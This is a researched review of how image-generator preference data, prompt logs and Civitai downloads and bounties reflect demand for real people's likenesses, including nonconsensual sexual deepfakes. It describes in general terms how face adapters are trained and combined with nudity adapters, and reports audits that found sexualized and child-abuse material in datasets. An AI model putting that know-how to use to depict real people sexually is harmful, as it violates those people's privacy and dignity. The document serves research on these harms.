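# Preference optimization in image generation and the demand for real people's likenesses

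## What is preference data, and how does it come to contain real people?

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Preference data are records of what people ask these models for, which of several pictures they pick and, in a looser sense, which models they download, like or pay somebody to make. Developers use much of this material to tune their generators towards pictures that people prefer. This practice is now routine. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and the video generators MovieGen and HunyuanVideo among the large systems that went through preference-based training after their main training.

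Real people enter the data because users ask for them. A user types the name of an actor or politician, or supplies photographs of a coworker, and the request can be logged with requests for castles and cats. Some of the requests for real people are sexual, and the person in the picture usually has no say.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

The description a user types is called the prompt. Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, and *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) explains how they work. In training, developers add noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it, guided by a text. To make a new picture, a separate component first turns the prompt into a list of numbers. The model then starts from pure random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by those numbers, until a picture remains. Different starting noise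 leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of pictures, and a site can show a user two of them and ask which is better.

A base model is an image generator that has finished its main training but has not yet been tuned on preferences. Developers train it on enormous collections of captioned pictures, largely from the web, where a film star's face appears many times beside the star's name. The base model can therefore often draw that face from the name alone. It can't do this for someone with little or no public presence.

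LoRA adapters can supply what an image model is missing. Some developers let people download a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on pictures of their choice, which is called fine-tuning. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a user who trains a model on pictures of cows to get better images of livestock. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only some small extra matrices in the model's layers. The result is a small file that a user loads with the base model to add one subject or style, such as a way of painting, a type of clothing, or one person's face.

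### Likenesses, deepfakes and intimate images

A likeness is the face, body or voice by which others can recognise a real person. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically depicts an identifiable real person. Many deepfakes are sexual, but the term also covers those that aren't. Several US laws and bills use the term "digital replica" for a realistic computer-made imitation of someone's voice or appearance. Platforms and datasets label sexual, and sometimes violent, content as NSFW, short for "not safe for work".

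Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person, authentic or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. It includes leaked intimate photographs, which are not deepfakes, and excludes nonsexual deepfakes, such as a fake picture of a senator at a lectern. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) also uses NCII as the umbrella term, but notes that the literature has no agreed definitions and lists competing labels, such as NSII, SNEACI and AI-IBSA. Some of these labels cover only explicit images, some cover any intimate image, and some cover only AI-generated images, so two studies may not be counting the same thing.

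Some of the people in the pictures are public figures, who are widely known through office, work or fame. They include film stars and singers, who are usually called celebrities, and politicians and senior officials, most of whom are not. Others are private persons, who are not widely known. Influencers with small followings fall in between, and the labels on model-sharing sites don't reliably show which group they belong to. Hawkins and colleagues found a model tagged "Celebrity" whose subject had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Researchers can also miss private persons more easily. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, found that non-celebrities made up 55.78% of the targets of sexual AI imagery there. It attributes their absence from earlier work partly to pictures of them being scattered and not widely shared.

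People may object to pictures of themselves that are not abusive. The United States strongly protects political speech about public figures, including AI-generated material. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Montana could not stop a former legislator and a political committee from using AI-generated ads in that year's election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*), finding that the state's restrictions likely violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). Other pictures are unwelcome, and may be damaging, without being sexual. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes fakes on X that make celebrities look emaciated, or show them heavily pregnant with a bottle of liquor.

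Sexual images of people made without their consent are abuse, and the harm can begin before anyone but the maker has seen them. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) ties several sexual harms, such as the use of deepfakes to silence or threaten women, to distribution, but it ties the infringement of sexual privacy to the making of the image. A site that collects preference data by generating two such images and asking the user to choose one has already made both, so this harm can occur even if neither is shared.

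### One request, from prompt to training data

Suppose that, to generate a picture, a user types the name of a well-known film actor followed by "in a red coat on a rainy street at night". The example is invented, but its steps are those of the web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues used to collect *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), one of the main open preference datasets.

The app logs the prompt and the generator draws two pictures. One shows a face that is unmistakably the actor's on a flat, grey street, and the other has beautiful light but a face that could be anybody's. The user picks the first, though the app also accepts a tie. The prompt, the two pictures and a label for the winner go into the dataset as a preference pair. The app then replaces the losing picture with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. A persistent user can therefore add the same actor to the data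 many times. Kirstain and colleagues report 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts, an average of about 14.5 per prompt. In training, they gave less weight to examples from frequently recurring prompts to keep a small set of prompts from dominating.

Next, developers train a reward model on the pairs. A reward model takes in a picture, usually with its prompt, and outputs a score for how much people would like it. Training adjusts the model until the pictures people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual assumption that a wider gap between two scores means a person is more likely to choose the higher-scoring picture, and that each picture's score depends on its own qualities, not on the picture it was paired with. A reward model can therefore later score a single picture without comparing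 it to another.

The last step is preference optimization, which means changing the generator, or selecting among its outputs, so that the results score higher on human choices or on a reward model. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, show what this looks like at present. They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare the output of anonymous models, and used it to tune two strong generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. (The tuning itself ran through LoRA adapters, which are a general tool and not only a way to copy faces.)

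The request for the actor may well have made it into that process. For the tuning stage, Ban and colleagues kept about 10,000 prompts, using an automatic filter to remove any that depended on niche or obscure names. The filter allowed widely recognisable names, so it would pass a film star's name but reject a prompt that consisted of little more than a private person's name. Its purpose was to ensure quality by keeping only prompts from which an artist could draw a specific image, and it did not take consent into account.

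The actor's name is the same on both sides of the example pair, so the user's choice cannot show that people prefer pictures of this actor to pictures of someone else or of no one. The wish for a picture of this actor appears only in the prompt. If users regularly choose the picture in which the actor is recognisable, their choices can favour recognisable likenesses. A single pair cannot establish even this, because the two pictures differ in many respects and the user may have chosen the winner for another reason, such as the coat.

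The other feature is who gave permission. Kirstain and colleagues had explicit consent from their users to publish prompts and choices. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the site collects the prompts they submit and shares some of their feedback with model developers. A user's agreement cannot stand in for the agreement of a person named in the prompt. Records can also be reused beyond the site where they were made. *HPSv3* (2025), which presents a reward model, collected 331,955 images that users of the image generator Midjourney had made on the chat platform Discord, where users' preferences were also visible, and turned them into pairs for its own dataset.

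### Four records of demand

Prompts, choices, downloads and payments all get cited as evidence of what people want from image generators. They are evidence of different things.

A prompt log comes closest to a record of what people ask for. It can be used to estimate the prompt distribution, meaning how often each kind of request occurs, and it includes requests that no picture satisfied. It does not show why someone asked or what happened to the result. Its contents also depend on the rules of the site that kept it. Kirstain and colleagues blocked a list of NSFW phrases, banned users who generated NSFW content and then filtered the data, but acknowledged that some NSFW prompts and images remained. Their data therefore probably understate how many sexual requests those users would have typed on an unmoderated site. A prompt can also refer to a person without naming them. The request in the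 title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of synthetic intimate images on X, names only the chatbot, so a search for people's names would not identify it as a request for a particular person.

Choices between images are good evidence about small differences in quality between pictures of the same thing, but poor evidence about whether anybody wanted the thing. Both pictures may be bad. When Midjourney asked users to rate images for a new version in *V8 Rating Party!*, it warned them that the images were plain or bad on purpose. Raters picked the "more beautiful" of two images from random community prompts, so the person voting was generally not the person who had asked for the image. Other people can only partly predict what that person prefers. When Kirstain and colleagues had their own friends and colleagues guess which picture the person who wrote the prompt had preferred,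 the guesses scored 68.0% on a measure that gives half credit around ties, against 56.8% for random guessing. Ban and colleagues also found that votes were a weak guide to whether a picture contains every object the user requested, and had to add separate checks for that.

Downloads and likes come from sites where people share models, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face. A download shows that someone wanted a particular model, and when the model is an adapter for one person's face, there is little doubt that it is for making pictures of that person. But the user runs the file at home and may make thousands of pictures or none, which is why Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can use these sites to count the NCII that is actually made. Among the adapters for Flux (the predecessor of FLUX.2) that they examined on Civitai, deepfake models accounted for 21% of downloads but 17% of upvotes. People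 may be more willing to download such a model than to upvote it, though these figures alone can't show that.

Payment is the most explicit record of preference. On Civitai, users can post bounties, which are public requests for a custom model, adapter or image. The user describes what they want, usually attaches example pictures, and offers payment in the site's own currency, which sells at 1,000 units to the dollar. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 of these requests. A bounty is better evidence of what someone wants than a download is, because it includes a description and an offer of money. But 2,984 of the requests were for LoRA adapters, so most were for a tool, and the data doesn't include the images made with it. The data also doesn't show buyers' motives or the side payments that some mentioned in comments.

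Bounties also reflect the demand of a few enthusiasts more than that of the public. The most active fifth of those who requested deepfakes posted about 56% of such requests. Where consent came up, it was impossible to check. In four cases the buyer claimed to be the person in the pictures or that person's spouse, and in one of these the buyer made the claim only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request.

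### Two meanings of "optimizing for preference"

Engineers use "preference optimization" to mean the process in the actor example, in which human choices, often through a reward model, change what a generator draws or which of its pictures a user sees. People also say that a site or product "optimizes for preference" when its owners run it so that popular content earns visibility, status or money. This can have an effect without any change to a model. For example, the accounts that post the fake paparazzi shots on X tend to be verified, Harrison Dupré notes, so X may pay them if a post goes viral. If the fakes multiply, it is because people post more of them in response to that reward.

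Researchers can measure the effect of training on choices by comparing a generator's output before and after training, on the same prompts. Measuring the effect of a site's rewards requires tracking what its users make and request over time, then ruling out other causes, such as a better base model released in the same month.

Midjourney's *Personalization (--p)* announced a feature that learns a user's taste from votes on pairs of images and likes on the site's public gallery. The same page describes how the generator normally fills in whatever a prompt leaves unsaid as "the combined biases and preferences of our community". People can only like what a gallery shows them, so a company that feeds likes back into its generator also feeds back its own decisions about which pictures to display.

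## What do prompt logs and preference datasets show about demand for real people?

Companies that run image generators rarely publish their logs, so outside researchers depend on a handful of open datasets. The best known are from 2022 and 2023, and the generators behind them are long out of date. Users in these datasets regularly asked for politicians and celebrities, sometimes in sexual contexts, but the datasets don't show what share of all requests this was.

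### The celebrity cluster in DiffusionDB

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images and the prompts behind them, including about 1.8 million unique prompts. They were scraped from the official Discord server of Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. Users there typed prompts to a bot that replied with images, and early users could do this before the model's public release in August 2022. The server's rules banned NSFW images and personal information in prompts, so this log, like Pick-a-Pic, probably understates sexual requests. It probably also understates how often users would name private individuals.

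To see what people were asking for, Wang and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for prompts with similar meanings, and plotted the lists on a two-dimensional map. Prompts about art filled one side and prompts about photography the other. The photography prompts formed two clusters, one for non-human objects and one for celebrities. Requests for celebrities were common enough to form a distinct group among 1.8 million prompts. The map doesn't show how many there were, and its layout is only approximate because reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts the distances between prompts.

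Some of this demand probably went unmet. When Wang and colleagues placed two million of the images on the same map, portraits clustered where the prompts had clustered around movies. They suggest that the model had difficulty generating photorealistic faces, so some pictures looked more like art.

Their search for harmful uses came closest to measuring demand for real people. They used named entity recognition, software that finds names in a text and labels them as people, places and so on. More than 65,000 images (about 0.5% of the total) came from prompts that included "Donald Trump", and more than 48,000 (about 0.3%) came from prompts that included "Joe Biden". These figures count images rather than requests, and users made nearly eight images per unique prompt on average. Some of the prompts mocked the politicians, and others described scenes that could pass for news, such as an arrest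 in handcuffs.

Female celebrities also came up frequently, behind artists and influential politicians. Some prompts placed them in sexual contexts that Wang and colleagues thought could amount to nonconsensual pornography, but they don't report how many. The dataset's NSFW scores are too inaccurate to give a reliable count. When Wang and colleagues checked their classifiers against samples they had labelled by hand, only about 36% of the prompts flagged by the text classifier were NSFW, and it caught an estimated 67% of all NSFW prompts. The image classifier did worse, at about 32% and 30%.

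### From the log into preference datasets

DiffusionDB records what people requested but not which pictures they chose, so other researchers soon turned its prompts into preference data. *ImageReward* (2023) describes one such dataset, ImageRewardDB, which started from 10,000 candidate DiffusionDB prompts, each with four to nine images from the same source. Annotators sorted the prompts into categories and flagged problematic ones. They also rated the images for match to the prompt, quality and harmlessness, and then ranked them. This yielded 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. Because of the harmlessness rating, a sexual picture of an actress could lose points for its content, which users of the Pick-a-Pic app were never asked to judge.

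For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected new data from the same Discord community and built what became the first Human Preference Dataset. After the server's bot sent up to four pictures, a user could send one they liked back for refinement, and the researchers recorded this as a choice. They collected 25,205 choices by 2,659 people, all from December 2022 and January 2023.

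The dataset excludes the small portion of pictures that users made from another image, because an uploaded image might contain private information. It is therefore missing the requests most likely to involve a private person.

Several of the same researchers then built a much larger successor, HPD v2, which contains 798,090 choices on about 434,000 images (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). Roughly 79,000 of the 107,515 training prompts came from DiffusionDB, and the rest from COCO Captions, a collection of short descriptions of everyday photographs.

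Wu and colleagues found the DiffusionDB prompts cluttered with style words, so for HPD v2 they had ChatGPT rewrite each one as a plain sentence, without authors, websites or remarks about image quality. One of their examples was originally a portrait of "a robert redford by greg rutkowski" as the Star Wars character Jacen Solo. (Greg Rutkowski is a digital illustrator whose name was popular with prompt writers.) ChatGPT's version keeps the character but drops both the illustrator and the actor. Wu and colleagues told ChatGPT to remove authors but did not mention actors, so the removal of Redford seems to have been accidental. This is a single example, so it can't show how often this happened.

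The decision to take HPD v2's photo prompts from COCO Captions probably removed more celebrities. HPD v2 groups its prompts into animation, concept art, painting and photo. DiffusionDB's celebrity cluster lay among its photography prompts, so COCO captions, such as one about skis leaning on a gate, probably replaced much of the material in which requests for celebrities were concentrated. This is an inference from how HPD v2 was built, and nobody appears to have checked it against the prompts.

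Some names remained in the prompts. Wu and colleagues' guidelines asked the 57 paid annotators to take special care with capitalised names, which machine translation could garble, and to search for sample images of anything unfamiliar. An annotator following this advice would have looked up an unfamiliar actor's face before ranking pictures for a prompt about that actor. The guidelines also put visual appeal ahead of match to the prompt, so a good likeness could rank below a more attractive picture of somebody else.

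Both Human Preference Datasets come with a datasheet, in which the researchers answer standard questions about how they made the dataset and what it contains. In both datasheets, they write that the prompts may contain sensitive information, "such as public figures and religious beliefs", but answer "No" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, directly or indirectly. These answers are compatible only if "individuals" means the users and annotators, whose names the datasets omit, and not the people users asked to see.

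HPDv3, the 2025 dataset used to train the reward model HPSv3, moved away from the old Discord prompts and follows the categories of Midjourney users' prompts, so it should reflect recent tastes better. The categories don't show how many real people the data contains, though, because a category such as portraits can include both film stars and invented faces.

### Pick-a-Pic and the pictures its users chose

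Kirstain and colleagues wanted the people who wrote the prompts to choose between the pictures, rather than paid annotators. They advertised their web app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users signed in with a Gmail or Discord account and compared pictures two at a time, as in the actor example. The first public version of the dataset held over 500,000 examples from about 35,000 distinct prompts. They screened it with a list of NSFW phrases, which they did not release.

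This screening missed a great deal. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues audited the dataset with a method they call Concept2Concept in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024). A vision model labels what is visible in each picture, such as "woman", "jacket" or "beach". The auditors then check which labels tend to occur together and trace suspicious combinations back to their pictures and prompts.

The analysis used ten random samples of 1,000 rows each from the training data. It included only the picture the user preferred in each row, or one of the two at random if the user declared a tie, on the reasoning that a model would be rewarded for producing similar pictures.

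In the chosen pictures, the label "girl" appeared with labels such as "young", "naked", "underwear" and "lingerie", and "woman" appeared with "naked" and "lingerie". Some of these pictures came from prompts that hadn't asked for anything sexual. For example, "Japanese redhead woman" produced a naked figure. Abdel Magid and colleagues found unrequested sexualization of men and boys as well. They also found pornography and child sexual abuse material.

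A list of banned phrases can't catch a sexual picture that came from an innocent prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the list had also missed prompts that explicitly asked for child nudity, violence or sexual content. They sent the identifiers of the flagged rows to Kirstain and colleagues, who responded promptly and took the dataset offline.

The audit shows that this material was in the data and that users had chosen some of it, but it is weaker evidence that they preferred it. Abdel Magid and colleagues excluded the losing pictures, so they can't show whether a naked figure beat a clothed one or another naked figure with worse hands. In the second case, the pair would teach a reward model about hands. Some of the "chosen" pictures also came from ties. Comparing winners with losers on the same prompts would show whether users preferred this material. The audit also gives no rate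 for any of the harmful material and did not look for named people, so it can't show how many of the sexualized pictures depicted someone real.

### Which of these datasets researchers still use

Researchers continued to use Pick-a-Pic after its withdrawal. Taking a dataset offline doesn't erase copies already downloaded. In May 2026, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reported using the first version to train image generators. In September, *FestDPO* (2026) evaluated a tuning method on the 500 test prompts of a later version, which has 851,293 pairs. In October, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) presented reward models fitted to individual users' recorded choices in the first version. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues trained on the data, is a separate file with its own uses.

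The Human Preference Datasets are also still used, though not always with much attention to their origins. *Towards General Preference Alignment* lists the test set of HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2, as one of its benchmarks, but describes that test set with the size and origin of the first Human Preference Dataset. The benchmark published with HPS v2 has 3,200 prompts. Those for animation, concept art and painting are derived from DiffusionDB, which collected requests that hobbyists typed to a Discord bot in 2022, so those requests can still affect how a new generator scores.

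### Six million prompts from Civitai

Later studies of prompts examined Civitai, which had much looser rules than the Discord server. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) collected the records of 6,546,165 images that users had posted there between October 2023 and April 2024. The share that the site rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73% in those seven months. The collection leaves out images that users made but did not post.

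The paper refers to 6.1 million unique prompts. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), which uses the same collection, counts 2,747,380 after standardising the text and removing duplicates. The lower figure better reflects how many different things people asked for. The prompts came from 52,905 contributors.

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues split the prompts at the commas and grouped the resulting phrases by meaning. Women were the most common subjects, and many phrases described their bodies, often in explicit terms. Named subjects included many anime characters.

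Real people are hard to find in these results, partly because of how the data were filtered. To keep the analysis manageable, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues dropped every phrase that occurred fewer than 500 times. A film star's name might appear that often, but a coworker's would not. They also removed the tags that tell a generator to load a LoRA adapter, because the tags carry little meaning as language. Yet such a tag can be the only sign that a prompt asks for a particular private person. Both steps make sense in a study of themes and style, but they remove much of the evidence about private persons.

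In a separate part of the study, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues searched the prompts for names to learn how often users borrow an artist's style. Their lists of the most popular names contain only artists. Rutkowski led most of the lists, appearing in 0.5% to 1.1% of prompts depending on the period. The software labels people's names regardless of profession, so it would have picked up actors and singers too, and their absence from the published lists is not evidence that users didn't name them.

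The collection also records likes. In *Patterns of Creativity*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) tried to predict the number of likes on about 200,000 of the images from their prompts. Feminine subjects were the strongest predictor, associated with about 4.4 more likes when the other features were held constant. Unusual camera angles, fantasy elements, flattering adjectives and details of breasts also predicted more likes. The reported p-values are far too large for the tiny standard errors printed next to them, so the exact coefficients deserve some caution. The features describe women in general, so the regression can't show whether a recognisable woman attracts more likes than an invented one.

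### The missing count of named people

The papers on DiffusionDB, Pick-a-Pic, the two early Human Preference Datasets and Civiverse do not report the share of prompts that name a real person. Someone with access to the prompts could calculate it from the text alone.

Researchers measuring demand for real people would first have to decide whether to count prompts, preference pairs or users. Wu and colleagues found that prompts repeated more than 50 times made up 4.7% of the unique prompts in Pick-a-Pic but 34.9% of its examples, so counting prompts and counting pairs could give very different results. Counting pairs better shows what a reward model trains on, while counting users would best show how widespread the interest is.

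The next step is to run name-recognition software over the prompts and match the names it finds against a database of known people. Human readers would then label a random sample to measure the software's mistakes. Two error rates matter. Precision is the fraction of flagged prompts that really ask for a real person, and recall is the fraction of all such prompts that the software flags. The corrected estimate is then:

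true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

Suppose, hypothetically, that the software flags 20% of prompts, with 40% precision and 80% recall. The corrected share is then 10%, half the flagged share.

Large corrections like this are likely, because people use names in prompts for many purposes. Wu and colleagues estimate that Rutkowski's name appears in around 15% of DiffusionDB prompts. Users who typed his name generally wanted a painting in his style, not a picture of him. An uncorrected count of names in DiffusionDB would largely be a count of illustrators. The Redford prompt contains three names, and only the actor's is used to request a real person's likeness.

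Fictional characters similarly complicate counts of requests for real people. Of the ten sample prompts that Kirstain and colleagues print from Pick-a-Pic, one asks for Darth Vader and another for Alexander the Great. Software could label both as people, though Darth Vader is fictional and Alexander died more than 2,000 years before photography. Characters from live-action films can also cause an undercount, because a user who types only the character's name may get the face of the actor who played the part.

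The software would miss other requests. Many prompt writers don't capitalize names, and name-recognition software often relies on capital letters. Some requests contain no name because the user has uploaded a photograph or loaded an adapter instead. The names of private people are the hardest to identify, since no database lists them and a reader can't tell whether "Anna Miller" is the user's neighbour or someone the user made up. A careful count could give a decent estimate for public figures, but at best a lower bound for private people.

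### Are these users like everyone else?

Even a perfect count would describe only the people in the datasets, who are an unusual group. Wang and colleagues suspected that their early users were AI art enthusiasts with experience of other generators, and 98.3% of the unique prompts were in English. Wu and colleagues warn that their first dataset leans towards the tastes of people active on one Discord server. Pick-a-Pic reached a wider public through social media, but its users were still people willing to test an experimental app without pay. Kirstain and colleagues argue that their prompts represent what people want to generate better than COCO captions do. That is surely right, but COCO captions describe other people's photographs, so the comparison is weak evidence that the prompts are representative.

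Later studies can narrow the group further. *Personalize at Test Time* required many choices per person, so it kept only the 631 users with the most preference pairs. Its results describe the most persistent users of an app that already attracted enthusiasts.

Content rules also affect who uses each service. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues point out that services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly restrict NSFW material, which may drive people who want it to open tools and sites like Civitai. If so, the high share of sexual images there would overstate interest in them among users of image generators as a whole. DiffusionDB probably understates that interest, because the people whose prompts it records knew that moderators could remove their requests.

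DiffusionDB and Civitai prompts differ widely, partly because they come from different communities. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared 1.8 million prompts from each. Artists, painting techniques and portraits were prominent in DiffusionDB, whereas nudity and revealing clothing were disproportionately common in the Civitai sample. Rutkowski's name appeared in around 15% of DiffusionDB prompts but only about 1% or less of Civitai prompts. The collections are also a year or more apart and involve different models, so the community can't explain the whole gap. Still, because the frequency of one artist's name differs more than tenfold between two groups of hobbyists, a count of celebrities from either group would be a poor guide to what the general public asks for.

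## What do downloads and paid requests show, and who is targeted?

Real people are easier to count on model-sharing sites than in prompt logs. People who upload an adapter for a particular face usually want others to find it, so they often put the person's name in the title and may add a tag such as "Celebrity". Likeness models, meaning models or adapters made to depict a particular real person, were about 15% of what people shared on Civitai in both 2023 and 2024. Nearly all depicted women.

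Most of this evidence covers what users shared and requested on Civitai before May 2025, when the site banned models of real people. The technology news site 404 Media reported the ban in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

### Almost 15 million downloads

Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every Civitai model with the "Celebrity" tag. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate any pictures with the models, so their count relies on uploaders' labels rather than tests of what the models can draw.

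Downloads are spread across many models. The hundred most popular had about 1.43 million downloads, a little under a tenth of the total, and the rest averaged roughly 390 each. These figures count downloads rather than users, and one user may download hundreds of models.

*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the site flagged 13,516 of 87,042 models, or 15.53%, as depicting real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) collected the records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models from Civitai, and found that 33,804 adapters, or 15.27% of all adapters, carried a "person of interest" flag. The number of likeness models grew to about two and a half times its earlier level in the thirteen months between the two counts, but the total number of models on the site grew about as fast.

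Wei and colleagues also give much higher figures, classifying 23.54% of models and 32.98% of images as deepfakes. They based these figures on tags, using ChatGPT to sort the tags into themes and then correcting the results by hand. The deepfake theme included the tags "realism" and "realistic", so a realistic picture of an invented woman could count as a deepfake. The figures based on the site's flag are more reliable.

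Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in their names, leaving out those with few downloads. They read the names and descriptions to decide which models were made to generate a real person's likeness. On Civitai, 11% of the Stable Diffusion adapters were likeness adapters, compared with 35% of the Flux adapters. Flux came out in August 2024, and by the end of the year users had downloaded its likeness adapters 721,705 times. The Stable Diffusion likeness adapters in the sample took more than two years to reach 759,049 downloads.

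In December 2024, 44.3% of new Flux adapters with at least 250 downloads depicted real people. This is not the share for all of Civitai or for what people asked Flux to draw. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "anime" on about a third of the site's models, and people who wanted photographs of real faces probably had more reason to switch to Flux than people who wanted cartoon characters.

### Paid requests

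The figure for bounties is much smaller. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025, of which 323 (6.7%) were requests for a real person's likeness. They classed 299 of these as safe for work (SFW) and 24 as NSFW. Across all bounties, including those that didn't involve a real person, the average payment was $5.30 for SFW requests and $6.00 for NSFW ones.

Requests for real people were only slightly more concentrated among heavy users than bounties overall. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of bounties for real people, compared with 53% of all SFW bounties and 49% of all NSFW bounties.

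The split between 299 non-NSFW requests and 24 NSFW ones is a poor guide to how many buyers wanted sexual pictures. Ghosh and colleagues classed a request for a real person as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or higher. A request with an explicit description but example photographs of a clothed person would therefore be among the 299.

The 24 may also be too low for another reason. Ghosh and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to find requests for real people, but it refused to process very explicit pictures, so they gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties with NSFW pictures. It could easily have missed a request in which only a photograph showed that the person was real. A human annotator checked the flagged requests and removed 23 mistakes, but this check could not recover requests the model had missed.

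### How labels hide intent

A buyer who wants sexual pictures of someone does not need to say so. Civitai users could combine an adapter for a person with any of the site's pornographic ones, according to 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*. Clothed photographs are enough to train an adapter on a person's face, and a second adapter can supply the nudity. Wagner and Cetinic found that an adapter for nude bodies was among the most popular on the site, with 363,060 downloads.

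Explicit labels are rare. Hawkins and colleagues found that 14.5% of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but only 77 models were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw". In a sample they labelled by hand, they classified 257 models as both sexual and of a real person, usually because the person was known for adult work. A few uploaders were more open, including one who wrote that the model's training pictures were NSFW and that its output would lean the same way.

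The site's terms gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. At the time of the study, Civitai prohibited showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context" and let people request the removal of their likeness. It did not expressly prohibit models of real people made without their consent. An uploader could therefore advertise a likeness adapter with non-sexual sample pictures and stay within the wording of the rules, regardless of what others made with it.

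Hugging Face had a stricter rule, which prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues found that none of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent, yet the site hosted almost 200 likeness models from their sample. They state in their abstract that the models violate the hosting platforms' terms. Their analysis supports this for Hugging Face, but for Civitai it supports only the weaker claim that the models went against the intent of the terms.

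Civitai put a notice on many bounties for real people. The notice allowed only safe-for-work (SFW) pictures and noncommercial use, and offered the person depicted a way to have the bounty removed. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the SFW bounties for real people but on only 58.3% of the NSFW ones. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 24 bounties, 14 of which had the notice, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The site does not explain how it decided where to put the notice.

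In August 2024 Civitai banned all bounties for real people's likenesses. Ghosh and colleagues found that users kept posting these bounties, and that some were still on the site when the paper was written. They do not compare the number of requests before and after the ban, so it may still have reduced them.

### How large is the demand?

Civitai had more than a hundred "Celebrity" models for every bounty that asked for a real person. The two studies are consistent, since Hawkins and colleagues counted what people had made and what others downloaded for free, while Ghosh and colleagues counted what people would pay for, which was mostly something they could not find or make themselves. Someone who wants pictures of a famous actress has little reason to post a bounty when several adapters for her already exist.

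Supply can also exceed demand. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, and probably no one had asked for most of them. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one of these models.

Likeness models are also used less, on average, than other models. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, Flux adapters for real people averaged about 665 downloads each on Civitai, and other Flux adapters about 1,370. Wei and colleagues found a similar gap across the whole site, with averages of 582 and 1,539 downloads, though their comparison group includes base models, which people need for any kind of image. They also found that likeness models made up 15.53% of all models but produced only 5.46% of the images on the site.

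That last figure covers only the images that users posted. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so users had good reason not to post them. Likeness models probably account for a larger share of the images people make than of the images they post.

Anyone who treated these records as votes for what an image generator should draw would get very different answers from each.

| What was counted on Civitai | Period | Share depicting or requesting real people | Source |
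|---|---|---|---|
| Models the site flagged | to December 2023 | 15.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| Posted images made with those models | to December 2023 | 5.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| Adapters the site flagged | to January 2025 | 15.3% | Wagner and Cetinic |
| New Flux adapters with at least 250 downloads | December 2024 | 44.3% | Hawkins and colleagues |
| Bounties | October 2023 to January 2025 | 6.7% | Ghosh and colleagues |

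A more recent count is lower still, but it can't show a decline. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for models that openly advertise uses the sites prohibit or restrict. In data up to May 2026, they found 23,947 such models, of which 935 advertised a real person's likeness. They searched with about ten keywords for each kind of use, so they would often have missed an adapter labelled only with a name, and they describe their total as a lower bound.

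### Women, actors and very few politicians

Every study that reports the sex of the people depicted found that most were women. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 2,083 likeness models by hand and found that 96% depicted women (their subtotals add up to 2,081). Of the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 were of women, one was of a man and two were of mixed groups. The imbalance was slightly smaller among bounties, where 289 of the 323 were for women and 31 for men.

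Film and television is the most common occupation, with 46 of those hundred models, followed by music with 25, adult work with 14 and internet fame with 13. Actors and actresses were also the largest group among the people named in bounties.

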